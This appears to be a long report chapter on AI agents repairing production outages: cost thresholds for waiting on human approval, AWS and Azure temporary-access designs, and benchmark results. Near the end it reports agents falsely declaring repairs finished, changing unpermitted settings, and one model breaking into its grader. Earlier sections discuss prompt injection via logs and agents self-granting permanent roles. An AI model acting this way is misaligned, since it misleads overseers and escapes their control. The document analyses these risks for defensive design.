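Whether an agent should wait for a person depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong fix. Suppose an outage costs r dollars a minute and a person will take t minutes to respond. The agent's fix has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong fix does extra damage D. Assume for now that the person would catch a wrong fix and apply the right one.

If the agent's fix is right, acting at once saves the cost of the wait, which is rt. If the fix is wrong, acting at once saves nothing, because the outage continues until the person arrives, and it adds the damage D. On average, acting at once pays if (1 − p) × rt is greater than p × D, which is the same as

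p < rt / (rt + D)

At the shop, r is $500 a minute and t is 12 minutes, so rt is $6,000. If the agent restarts the database and the restart goes badly, adding 80 minutes of outage, D is $40,000 and the threshold is 6,000 / 46,000, or 13%. If the agent's fix could instead destroy order records at a cost of $2 million, the threshold falls to 0.3%.

A 10% chance of error is between those two thresholds. On average, acting at once gains the shop $1,400 when D is $40,000 and loses it $194,600 when D is $2 million.

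This calculation favors reversible fixes because the damage stops when somebody undoes them. If a wrong pool size would keep the checkout down for five more minutes, D is $2,500 and the threshold is 71%. By this estimate, the shop should have let its agent restore the pool at 02:18, as long as the shop had a way to detect and reverse a failed attempt.

An irreversible fix has no such limit, and the company would need much better evidence about the agent. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 13%, the company would need to see about 22 similar repairs in a row without a mistake. For a rate below 0.3%, it would need about 1,000. Hardly any company has had 1,000 similar outages, and the estimate of D would be a guess anyway. A person should therefore approve irreversible changes, even at $500 a minute.

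But this calculation assumes that the approver catches every wrong fix, and someone who woke up a minute ago will miss some. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when requests are too frequent or made under time pressure. Suppose the approver misses a share m of the wrong fixes. The shop suffers the damage from those fixes whether it waits or not, so waiting prevents only (1 − m) × D on average. The threshold becomes rt / (rt + (1 − m) × D).

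| Extra damage from a wrong fix | Threshold if the approver catches every error | Threshold if the approver misses half |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 71% | 83% |
| $40,000 | 13% | 23% |
| $2 million | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Waiting for approval is less worthwhile when the approver is tired. If the fix is easy to undo, that is a reason to let the agent act. It changes very little in the $2 million case, because an agent still couldn't plausibly demonstrate an error rate as low as 0.6%. But approval is weak protection in that case, because with a 10% chance of error and an approver who misses half of the errors, the shop still faces an average of $100,000 in damage per incident. It would do better to look for a reversible fix or wake a second person.

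*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. The calculation accounts for errors that spread when an agent builds on earlier actions that nobody checked, but it has no separate term for an outage whose cost rises the longer it lasts. In the paper's example, where the harm per action is a third of the cost of review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

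Spreading errors matter to the shop if the first repair fails. If the agent sets the pool to 200 and the checkout stays down, its diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete. That makes p higher for its next idea than for its first, so a person should decide what to try next.

### Choosing between acting, escalating and doing nothing

The values of p and D differ from one fix to the next, so an agent has to estimate them during the incident. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that does roughly this. For each incident, it can carry out a proposed repair, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing.

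The researchers model the choice as a constrained Markov decision process, in which a controller makes a series of decisions to maximise one quantity while keeping another under a ceiling. Here it maximises successful repairs while limiting false remediations, which are repairs that fail or make things worse.

The controller scores each candidate repair on three risks. Blast radius is how much of the system the repair could disturb. Irreversibility is how likely it is that a rollback would fail or take too long. Uncertainty is how much five separately trained prediction models disagree about the outcome. If any score exceeds its limit, the controller rejects the repair, however likely it is to work. A single combined score could hide large differences in risk. In the researchers' example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart disturbs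 far more services and is much harder to undo.

The controller ranks the remaining repairs by how likely they are to succeed, based partly on the eight most similar past incidents. It carries out the top-ranked one only if that seems more useful than calling a person.

Dai and colleagues tested the controller on Train Ticket, a test application with 41 services, using 1,664 fault events of 11 kinds. The training records came from a simulated operator who sometimes chose badly, not from real engineers. The controller's false remediation rate was 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook and 21.4% for a language model with no safety checks. Without the risk limits, the controller's rate rose to 20.1%. The controller escalated 36.5% of the time and resolved 78.6% of incidents, including those that a person finished, compared with 76.1% for the runbook.

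These results are good, but the controller exceeded its 10% ceiling. Lowering the ceiling to 5% reduced the rate to 7.8% and raised escalations to 48.2%. A company that needs to keep the rate below 10% should set the ceiling lower than 10%.

The 11.2% also seems to be a share of all incidents, including those the controller escalated. If so, about 18% of the repairs it made itself were false. That is above the shop's 13% threshold, although many failed repairs would cause much less than $40,000 in damage.

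The controller escalates less often when on-call staff are busy, which is a debatable design choice. At a high workload, it escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for a version with a fixed threshold. This saves staff attention for the most doubtful cases. But staff tend to be busiest in the biggest outages, when a wrong fix can also do the most harm, and many companies would rather call in more people.

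### Trying the fix on a copy first

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that estimates the damage a repair could do by testing it in a sandbox, a simplified replica of production. A language model can propose five types of action, such as restarting a service or rolling back a configuration. The sandbox replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the proposed action and simulates the next 60 seconds. The estimated damage, or blast radius, depends on which nearby services get worse, for how long, and how much traffic they carry.

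GuardedAct then calculates a score called rollback confidence:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − v)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions for that incident. The value v is how easily staff can undo that type of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback. GuardedAct carries out the action if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

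The researchers injected five faults into a test social network, 100 times each. One was an invalid setting, much like the shop's. GuardedAct restored the service within five minutes in 87.4% of trials, compared with 64% when the language model acted directly. It also reduced the share of healthy services harmed by the repair from 25.6% to 5.2%. GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a person, and the sandbox took 8.2 seconds per action, a delay that would cost the shop about $70.

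Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to under 2%, but it increased the share of actions sent to a person from 5% to 80%. The recovery rate fell from 94% to 65% because more repairs had to wait. The researchers recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70.

With this formula and the default threshold, GuardedAct would never send a configuration rollback to a person, whatever happened in the sandbox. Restoring the shop's pool size is a configuration rollback, so v is 0.90. Even if it had the largest blast radius of all the candidates, it would score 1 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.90. Skipping human approval is fine for a pool size, but less so for an old configuration that reopens a security hole.

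Dividing by Bmax causes another problem because it makes each action's score depend on the alternatives. A restart passes if its blast radius is no more than about 44% of the largest, so it can pass simply because another candidate's is much larger. A company that adopts this design would probably want an absolute limit as well. The sandbox also can't correct a wrong diagnosis. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct may carry out an action that looks harmless in the sandbox but targets the wrong service.

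### Giving an agent more authority in stages

Both designs have been tried only on test applications. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of agents that repairs the production network of a major cloud provider. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group.

The agents have five levels of autonomy. At level 0 they only give advice. At level 1 they act after a person approves, and at level 2 they act alone and a person reviews the work afterwards. At level 3 they handle approved categories of incident without any human involvement, and at level 4 they can also revise their own procedures.

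To move up a level, the agents must perform well for a minimum period on several measures, including success rate, unnecessary or incorrect actions, rollbacks, and how often people overrule them. Demotion is automatic. If too many repairs fail in one category of incident, the agents drop to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Automatic demotion is the most useful part of the scheme because nobody has to find time to reduce the agents' authority after a run of bad repairs.

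Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures without a person, in minutes instead of hours. They act unnecessarily in under 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or the thresholds for promotion, so it is hard to judge how demanding the scheme is. The report suggests that a large company trusts staged autonomy, but it is weaker evidence that the stages are in the right places.

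The shop could copy the idea but apply the levels to fixes instead of incidents. An agent might respond to the same checkout outage by restoring a setting or rebuilding a database, and D differs greatly between the two. Restoring a previous setting could move to level 2 after a couple of dozen successes, but anything that deletes data should stay at level 1. Bilal and colleagues found that the research supports caution here, because the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose but much thinner for agents that change things.

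### What the engineer needs to see at 02:30

Palcuie describes how a buzzing phone puts a sleeping person in charge of an incident within half a second. The shop's engineer will then spend a minute or two deciding whether to trust the agent, at a cost of $500 a minute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a good test for what to show her: checking a proposal should take less effort than accepting it blindly.

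Microsoft's documentation includes a sample approval request, sent after an alert at 3:47 in the morning. The agent reports that a service is using 94% of its memory, memory use has climbed since 1:30, nobody has deployed anything recently, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It recommends a restart, which the approver can accept or deny. The request is short and the approver can check most of it, but it omits what the restart will interrupt and why the memory filled up. Another of Microsoft's samples includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

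AWS has its operations agent show the exact operation, the resource it will change and the steps to reverse it. For the shop, a good request would contain roughly this:

- The checkout has been failing since 02:10. Estimated loss so far: $10,000.
- At 01:55 a setting change cut the connection pool from 200 to 20. All 20 connections are in use.
- Proposed fix: set the pool to 200 and change nothing else.
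- To undo it: set the pool back to 20.
- Unknown: why the pool was cut.

The last line may be the most important, because a proposal looks safer than it is when the agent leaves out what it doesn't know. For example, the engineer might know that a colleague cut the pool on purpose to protect a struggling database, in which case restoring 200 connections could bring the database down too.

The request should also link to the record of the 01:55 change and to the live connection count. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that agents turn raw logs into evidence people can read, which helps at 02:30. But the agent's summary repeats any mistake in its diagnosis, and the engineer can open the original record in seconds.

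A fix that weakens security needs an explicit warning to the approver. In the Microsoft demonstration above, a web application failed because someone had switched off public access to its database. After someone clicked Approve, the agent switched public access back on and added a firewall rule. That ended the outage, but in a real company someone may have closed that access for a good reason. A tired approver who sees only "restore database connection" wouldn't think to ask why it was closed.

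The approver should also know how much they are approving. AWS's *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as examples of button labels. The broader option may save a second request, but it allows actions that nobody has examined yet, so exact approval is the better default in the middle of the night.

### If nobody answers

An approval request needs a time limit, and the defaults in general-purpose tools are often wrong for an outage. In AWS Systems Manager, which automates maintenance work, an approval step waits seven days by default, according to AWS.

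The shop could have the monitoring system page a second engineer after five minutes and a manager after ten. This takes little effort and shortens t for every kind of fix. The proposal should also expire, because production may have changed by the time somebody reads it. Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions* describes a simple version for silencing alerts, in which a proposal expires once the silence would no longer be useful. The shop's proposal should expire as soon as anyone changes the pool setting or the checkout recovers.

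If nobody answers, the case for acting gets stronger as the losses grow. After 30 minutes, rt is $15,000 and the threshold for a fix with $40,000 of possible damage rises from 13% to 27%. For the $2 million fix, it is still under 1%. So the shop could reasonably let the agent restore a previous setting after, say, ten minutes without an answer, but should never let it delete data just because nobody answered. Because an unanswered page doesn't count as approval, a person has to approve and sign that rule beforehand.

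The shop has no such rule. Its engineer answers at 02:30, reads the request and approves the fix, but the agent's account still can't change the pool setting.

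## Giving the agent temporary access

The shop's engineer has approved a change to one number, and the agent now needs write access to make it. Read access was enough for the agent to trace the failure to the 01:55 setting change, and it is enough for most diagnosis.

### Diagnosis mostly needs read access

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent posted a diagnosis, its evidence and a recommended next step in less than 14 minutes. The on-call engineer only had to decide what to do.

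The other 3.1% of calls are presumably things like ticket updates and messages, since the agent can't change anything in those accounts. An agent that also made repairs would write somewhat more. The percentage doesn't measure risk, because one bad write can do more damage than thousands of reads, but it is a good argument for giving an agent read access all the time and write access only once it has a fix to apply.

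Read access can still expose private data. Since August 2026, companies have been able to let AWS's operations agent decrypt data and run data queries, according to AWS's *What's new*. AWS warns that the agent doesn't filter out personal information when it summarises its findings, so a customer's name in a log could end up in an incident summary. To diagnose the pool failure, the shop's agent needed to read the setting, its history and the error counts, but not the orders.

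An agent with a "read-only" account may also be able to make changes. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels for Azure SRE Agent, Reader and Privileged. At both levels, the agent also receives the Monitoring Contributor role, which lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings across a whole subscription, the container in which a company groups its Azure systems. So even a Reader agent might be able to alter the alerts used to declare an emergency. A company using Azure should keep those alerts where the agent's account can't reach them, such as in a separate subscription.

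AWS enforces part of the separation between read and write access outside the model. Its agent can write and run code during an investigation, and since July 2026 AWS has run that code in an isolated virtual machine, behind a proxy that passes on only read operations. Text planted in a log could still lead the agent to a wrong diagnosis, but it couldn't make the code in the virtual machine change production.

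### Directed actions on AWS

Until August 2026, AWS's agent could open tickets and support cases but couldn't otherwise change a customer's systems. AWS listed this restriction first among its safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. On 25 August, AWS added "directed actions", operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform, which can include changes. Since then, the protection has depended on who approves a change and what the agent's credentials allow.

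Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature three days later and quotes AWS's guide to it. The procedure has six steps:

1. An administrator creates a role, which is a set of permissions that software can take on for a short time, and registers it with the agent. The administrator must also switch on agent actions, which are off by default.
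2. The agent investigates an incident and writes a mitigation plan. An operator then tells it to carry out the plan.
3. The agent pauses and asks the operator to approve the operation.
4. If the operator approves, AWS issues temporary credentials for the role. A session policy attached to those credentials limits them to the approved operation and resources.
5. The agent carries out the operation.
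6. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, links the approval and the action to the operator who approved it.

The approval in step 4 carries identifiers for the request and the paused call, so that the service resumes the right call. The decision has only two values, approved and rejected. AWS treats the label on the button, such as "Approve Broader", as optional background. A company should keep the label or the full request, because "approved" alone doesn't show how much the operator agreed to.

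### What the credentials allow

The role sets a ceiling on what the agent could ever do. The session policy can only narrow it, because AWS allows an operation only if both the role and the session policy permit it. AWS also maintains a list of operations that the agent supports, and the agent can include only those in a session policy. Finally, the agent refuses some operations whatever the role allows. Altogether:

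effective permission = (role ∩ session policy ∩ supported list) − refused operations

The symbol ∩ means that an operation counts only if it is on both sides. The supported list is strictly redundant in this formula because the agent builds the session policy from it. Keeping the list separate is still useful because AWS controls it, while the company writes the role and the operator's approval determines what the session policy should contain.

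Takayama lists three groups of operations that the agent refuses. The agent won't delete resources such as servers, databases or storage. It won't alter permissions boundaries, which cap the permissions that a role can have. It also won't pass a role to another service, because it could then use that service to do things its own credentials don't allow. An operator can't override these refusals by approving the operation, but the agent explains why it declined and, where possible, how a person could do the job.

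Suppose the shop's role allows changes to everything except identities, and AWS supports both changes to the pool setting and database restarts. Four requests would then turn out as follows:

| Operation | Role | Supported list | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pool to 200, as approved | Allows it | Includes it | Allows it | The change goes through |
| Restart the database, without approval | Allows it | Includes it | Does not allow it | The restart fails |
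| Restore a deleted database firewall rule | Allows it | Omits it | Cannot include it | The agent cannot make the change |
| Delete the orders database | Allows it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The agent refuses, even with approval |

The third row comes from Takayama's test. Takayama broke a demonstration system by deleting the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a mitigation plan that included adding an inbound rule. When Takayama told the agent to go ahead, AWS blocked the operation because it was not on the supported list, even though the role allowed it.

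Takayama then tried a second fault, a missing network route that had cut the application's connection. Adding a route was on the list. The agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked Approve, and the application recovered.

So the agent can propose a fix it can't apply, and the operator may learn this only after telling it to proceed. At the shop, each minute spent finding another way to apply the fix would cost $500. Mistakes in the role can also surface late. In October, AWS published a template for creating the role correctly, "so directed actions no longer fail at credential time". Since a successful diagnosis doesn't show that the agent can apply the fix, a company should run its most likely repairs from start to finish on a test system.

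The block in the first test may be sensible, because opening a firewall can expose a database. In the Microsoft demonstration described earlier, the Azure agent added a firewall rule after one click. Under AWS's limit, that outage would have continued until a person made the change, but someone would have had to look at the firewall.

### Narrowing the role

The role that Takayama used relies on a ready-made AWS policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026). This policy allows every operation on every resource except in nine identity and account services, where it allows only a few harmless reads. A company that uses it depends heavily on the session policy to limit the agent's access, and according to the guide that Takayama quotes, the agent writes the session policy itself.

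The shop would be safer writing its own role that allows changes only to the pool setting and a few other settings the agent may need to restore. Then even a badly written session policy couldn't let the agent restart the database. But any operation missing from the role will fail even after an operator has approved it, so somebody has to think through the likely repairs beforehand.

Permission policies also tend to restrict which operations the agent can perform on which resources, but not which values it can set. Credentials that let the agent set the pool to 200 would probably also let it set the pool to 2,000, which could overload the database. The shop needs a separate check on the number, such as a rule that the new value must match the last working one.

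AWS may offer another way to write such a rule. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service that AWS released in preview on 1 December. Companies write limits for their agents, and the service uses mathematical proof to check that the agents can't break them. AWS presents it as an answer to the complaint that agents spend too long waiting for people. A proof could perhaps guarantee that the agent never sets the pool above 200, but it couldn't show that 200 is the right number tonight if a colleague had cut the pool on purpose.

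AWS also renamed the agent AWS Ops Agent in late 2026, although the name DevOps Agent still appeared in AWS's change log at the end of October. The agent still runs nothing until a person approves it. AWS now says that customers can set limits for each account and each tool, and that the agent checks whether an action is safe before running it and whether the problem has gone afterwards. The supported list may have changed since Takayama's test, so a company should check the current one before relying on it.

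### Borrowing an administrator's access on Azure

Azure SRE Agent has its own identity. If that identity has read-only access, the agent can borrow an administrator's permissions, which Microsoft calls on-behalf-of access.

The agent first tries the command with its own identity. If Azure denies it, the agent reports the error and shows a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action". Once an administrator clicks the button, the agent reruns the command with that person's credentials. The administrator must be using a work or school account. According to Microsoft, the result then shows which administrator's permissions the agent used.

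If the administrator's own permissions are too weak, the command fails a second time. This could easily happen when the approver is a manager, who may not have permission to edit a database setting. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* gives an example in which a manager with the Administrator role approves the plan, and the agent then carries it out with its own identity or with borrowed access.

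In the simplest case, the agent borrows a person's permissions for one command. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says that the agent does not retain those permissions and returns to its own identity when the operation is complete. But in a "deep investigation", Microsoft says, the agent stores the borrowed token, encrypted, with the approval record and reuses it for every operation in that task, though not in other tasks. An administrator who means to approve one command may therefore be lending access for much longer than they realise.

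Autonomous mode could make this worse, because the agent may not need to ask again until the task ends. Before combining that mode with on-behalf-of access, a company should test what the agent can do after the first grant.

Microsoft also blocks the agent from running any delete or remove command, or any command for Key Vault, the Azure service that stores passwords and encryption keys. The agent can't modify a resource with a read-only lock, so a lock is a simple way to stop it from changing a critical database.

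Microsoft's examples of write commands that the agent can run include creating a role assignment, which is how Azure grants permissions. If the administrator can assign roles, the agent could use the borrowed credentials to give its own identity permanent write access. In Review mode, a person would have to approve that command, but a tired approver could mistake it for part of the repair. AWS's ready-made policy prevents this by excluding the identity service. On Azure, the people who lend access should use accounts that can repair production but can't assign roles.

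### Approving the change and lending the access

The two designs differ most in where the access comes from.

| | AWS directed actions | Azure on-behalf-of access |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the access | A role that the company created for the agent | The administrator who clicks the button |
| Scope | The approved operation and resources | The command, run with the administrator's own permissions |
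| Reuse | Credentials cover only the approved action | One command, or every operation in a deep investigation |
| Record | CloudTrail links the action to the approver | The result names the administrator, and the audit trail names the agent |
| Does the approver lend the access? | No | Yes |

AWS separates approval from access. An administrator decides in advance which actions the agent can be allowed to take, and an operator decides during an incident whether it should take one of them. On Azure, one person makes both decisions with a single click. In a small company, the same person may create the AWS role and approve its use, but they still make the two decisions at different times and can set up the role when they aren't in a hurry.

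The Azure design also requires someone who already has write access. If the shop's engineer doesn't have it, she must first get break-glass access for herself and then lend it to the agent, and by then it would be quicker to change the number herself. On AWS, she needs only the authority to approve.

Borrowed credentials make attribution harder too. A firefighter ID is a shared account, so its name in a log doesn't identify the person who used it. On-behalf-of access may conceal that an agent acted at all, because the command reaches the target system with the administrator's credentials. Microsoft's audit trail records which agent acted, so a reviewer should compare it with the log of the system that changed. At Ignite 2026, Microsoft announced that the agent would have its own identity in Teams. That should help colleagues recognise its messages, but it doesn't obviously help with commands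 that run on someone else's credentials.

For emergencies, AWS's arrangement seems better than Azure's if the company narrows the role. Azure's needs less preparation, so it is useful for faults that nobody planned for. It works best if the lender's own account is already limited.

### When the access should end

A company can end an agent's access after a set time, when the task is finished, or when someone closes the incident. Each of these can fail, so it is safest to use all three and end access at whichever comes first.

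A time limit ends the agent's access even if everybody forgets to revoke it. The shop can set the limit by adding up the time each step of the repair takes, then doubling the total to allow for delays. If changing the pool takes one minute, watching the checkout takes five, and undoing the change takes one more, the total is seven minutes and the limit would be about 15.

The time limit on access should start when the agent receives its credentials. The agent asked for access at 02:18, and the engineer answered at 02:30. If the shop had started a 15-minute limit at the time of the request, access would have expired at 02:33, leaving the agent at most three minutes to make and check the repair.

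An Azure agent with a permanent write role keeps its access until the company removes the role, even though its tokens are short-lived. According to Microsoft, the tokens for the agent's own identity last about an hour, but the software renews them automatically.

Access that ends with the task fits the work more closely. Microsoft issues a new single-use token for each tool call and keeps all credentials out of the text the model reads. This makes the credentials hard to steal, but an attacker who misleads the agent can still get it to misuse a token it never sees. It is also hard to decide when a task is over. If the agent decides, it controls how long it keeps its access, and a deep investigation could last for hours.

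Ending access when the incident closes suits a long repair with many steps, but people often leave an incident open after the service has recovered, perhaps to look for the cause or finish the paperwork. If the shop's ticket stayed open for three days, the agent would have write access that whole time for a seven-minute job. The agent also shouldn't control the ticket, or it could keep its access by leaving the incident open.

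### Renewal and expiry during a repair

Some repairs take longer than expected, so the agent needs a way to ask for more time, but it shouldn't be able to renew its own access. A sensible rule would require it to ask a person for an extension about five minutes before its access ends, list what it has changed and explain what remains. The extension should cover only the same operation and resource, and any other change should need a new request.

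The shop might allow one renewal and then hand the repair to an engineer. If the agent hasn't managed to change one setting in 30 minutes, another 15 probably won't help.

When access expires during a one-step repair, usually little goes wrong, because the change has either gone through or it hasn't. A repair with several steps is riskier. Suppose an agent needs to take a faulty server out of service, correct a setting and then return the server to use. If the agent's access expires after the first step, the server stays out of service and the remaining servers have to carry its load.

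The agent's tool can also stop while the credentials are still valid. Microsoft terminates a tool process when it reaches its own time limit, which could interrupt a long script. The time limits on the tool and the access should therefore both be longer than the longest step.

Before each step, the agent should check that its access will last long enough to finish the step and, if necessary, undo it. If it won't, the agent should stop and ask for a renewal. Each step should leave the system in a safe state wherever possible, so that an interruption does little harm. For the server repair, the agent could first check that the other servers have spare capacity.

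Undoing a repair may need a permission that the agent doesn't have. Undoing an addition usually means deleting something, and Azure's agent never runs delete commands, so it can add a firewall rule but can't remove it if the rule turns out to be a mistake. AWS's agent also won't delete resources, and its credentials cover only the approved operation, so a rollback may need a second approval. Restoring a setting doesn't require a deletion, because the agent only has to write the old value back. For other repairs, an engineer with the access to undo the repair should be available until it's clear that the repair worked.

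The shop could include the rollback in the original approval. The engineer would approve setting the pool to 200 and, if the checkout got worse, setting it back to 20. This gives the agent very little extra power and avoids the delay of asking her again. If she took two minutes to answer, the delay would cost the shop $1,000.

### Adding up the exposure

One rough way to compare these arrangements is to multiply the number of resources that an agent can change by the number of minutes for which it can change them. A standing write role over 200 resources for 30 days gives

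200 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 8,640,000 resource-minutes

Access to one resource for 15 minutes gives 15, which is 576,000 times smaller. The two middle rows of the table below show how much of the reduction comes from each restriction.

| Write access | Resources | Minutes | Resource-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, for 30 days | 200 | 43,200 | 8,640,000 |
| One setting, for 30 days | 1 | 43,200 | 43,200 |
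| Everything, for 15 minutes | 200 | 15 | 3,000 |
| One setting, for 15 minutes | 1 | 15 | 15 |

Limiting the time reduces the exposure by a factor of 2,880, and limiting the resources reduces it by a factor of 200. In this example, a company that could do only one of the two should limit the time. Even 40 emergencies in a month, each with 15 minutes of access to one resource, would add up to only 600 resource-minutes.

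The calculation also shows why reusing a borrowed token matters. If an administrator can change 200 resources and lends the agent that access for a two-hour investigation, the exposure is 24,000 resource-minutes. That is still far less than the exposure from a standing role, but it is 1,600 times what the shop's repair requires.

But the calculation weights every resource equally. A test server counts as much as the orders database, and a network route counts as one resource even if every application depends on it. The calculation also doesn't account for what the agent can do to each resource, although permission to erase a database is more dangerous than permission to restart it.

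The risk also depends on when the agent has access. AWS gives the example of an agent that doubles the memory of a program that keeps restarting. This change is harmless on a quiet afternoon but less so while engineers are releasing a new version. The minutes of an emergency are probably riskier than average, because the agent is making changes, it may be working from a wrong diagnosis, and an attacker may have caused the outage to get the agent that access. A standing role is idle for most of the month, so the difference in risk is likely to be smaller than 576,000, though still large.

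The sum also excludes damage that lasts after the access has ended. An agent needs only a few seconds to write a bad setting, which then stays in place until someone notices. If the agent creates a new role assignment in those seconds, temporary access becomes standing access, and the calculation has to start again at 8,640,000.

A company could reduce that risk by excluding permission changes from every emergency grant, however short. The shop's grant excludes them by letting its agent write only to the pool setting for 15 minutes. The agent can return the setting to 20 without asking again.

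## Making the repair, checking it and withdrawing access

The shop's engineer approves the change at 02:32, and the agent receives write access to the pool setting for 15 minutes. At 02:33 it sets the pool back to 200. The checkout has been failing for 23 minutes, which has cost the shop $11,500.

Changing one number is a very simple repair. In tests of harder repairs, agents often choose the wrong fix for a fault they have diagnosed correctly. They also make the right fix and then spoil it, or report success before the service has recovered. These failures help show what should happen before the agent loses its write access.

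### A correct diagnosis can still lead to a wrong repair

In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) injected 302 faults into a demonstration shop and gave language models the resulting logs and measurements. Each model had to name the broken service and the type of fault, then choose a repair. Five models that were also given retrieved reference material named the right service at least 91% of the time. But even when they got the service and fault type right, 39.5–62% of their repairs were invalid, depending on the model.

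About two-thirds of the invalid repairs used the wrong operation, such as restarting a service that couldn't look up another service's address. Only about 1% had the right operation but the wrong target. When the researchers carried out one model's repairs on a live system, 146 of the 302 were valid and restored the service.

Strict marking explains some of this. None of the five models produced a valid repair for any of the 96 address faults, and at least one model often failed because its plan omitted a required detail. The researchers also tried a fixed table that matches each diagnosis to a standard repair. Given the correct diagnosis, the table's repairs were valid 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the best model. For familiar faults, following a written rule may work about as well as having a model choose the repair. The shop's rule could be to restore the last working pool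 size.

The models' repairs for overloaded processors were always valid, but their repairs for faulty web-traffic rules were valid between 15% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the fault. The right repair for those rules is to roll back a configuration. Restoring the shop's pool is also a configuration rollback, so the engineer had good reason to check the exact change.

Vague instructions make mistakes more likely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as restarting a service or rolling back its configuration, each worded in 32 ways. The agents worked without anyone confirming their actions. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required. These mistakes occurred in 27–46% of all runs, because agents often stopped or asked a question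 instead of acting.

Safety depended most on whether the instruction identified a single target. Of the runs in which agents acted, 68% were safe when the instruction gave an exact name, compared with under 9% when it used a phrase such as "the stale config" that fitted several objects. Warnings about the stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64% when it would affect shared or production systems.

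The software around the model also affected how often it asked clarifying questions. Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked one in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding tool, but in only 10.5% inside another tool, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's tool gives the model an easier way to ask.

Most of the models in that study were small, and stronger ones probably guess less. But naming the target takes no extra effort. The shop's approval request already includes it, whereas a request to "fix the checkout" would leave the agent to choose what to change.

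Agents have also done much worse than people at repairing databases. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 106 faults into running PostgreSQL databases and compared eight AI systems with human database administrators. The administrators repaired the database safely in 93.4% of cases, and the best AI system did so in 17.9%. Across all eight systems, 19.6% of runs restored the database but only 12.4% did so safely, which suggests that more than a third of these repairs broke a safety rule.

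That test dates from July 2026, and two of its AI systems used GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. Newer agents probably do better, although *DiagDBench* (2026), a November test with 454 database faults, found persistent limitations.

### Testing repairs under load and after a restart

A service can look healthy just after a repair and fail again when traffic rises or a server restarts. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to catch repairs that fail in this way. It has 20 tasks on three applications: a workplace chat service, a business management system and an online shop platform. Simulated users keep using the application while the agent works. The agent can read logs and measurements and change certain settings. It has an hour to repair the fault and declare that it has finished.

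The agent then stops, but the traffic continues for at least three minutes while two sets of hidden checks decide whether the repair passes:

- The outcome gate checks that the application is handling requests successfully and quickly enough.
- The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change and left protected data intact.

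The researchers ran ten models at several levels of reasoning effort, totaling 3,000 runs. The best combination of model and effort passed 64.3% of the time, and the average was about 38%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with 59% across its settings, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 54%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%.

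Fu and colleagues count 1,948 failed runs, although their pass rates imply closer to 1,860. Many runs failed for more than one reason:

| What went wrong | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| A fault, or the damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared that it had finished while the service was still outside normal limits | 756 |
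| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

The 782 repairs that didn't last are the best argument for a restart test. Each change was still in place when the agent said it had finished, so someone who checked only the setting would have approved the repair.

A successful test of the service can also mislead. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed one task so that an outside process put the database fault back about once a second, making a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had made a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

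More reasoning is a poor substitute for these checks. For the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest level and 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average cost of a run more than doubled.

The agent also must not have access to the system that checks the repair. In an early version of the test, the researchers forgot to include some of the submission requirements. Instead of completing the task, Claude Opus 5 broke into the part of the system that graded its work, and ran its own code there. At the shop, the monitoring system that declared the emergency, or an engineer, should determine whether the checkout has recovered.

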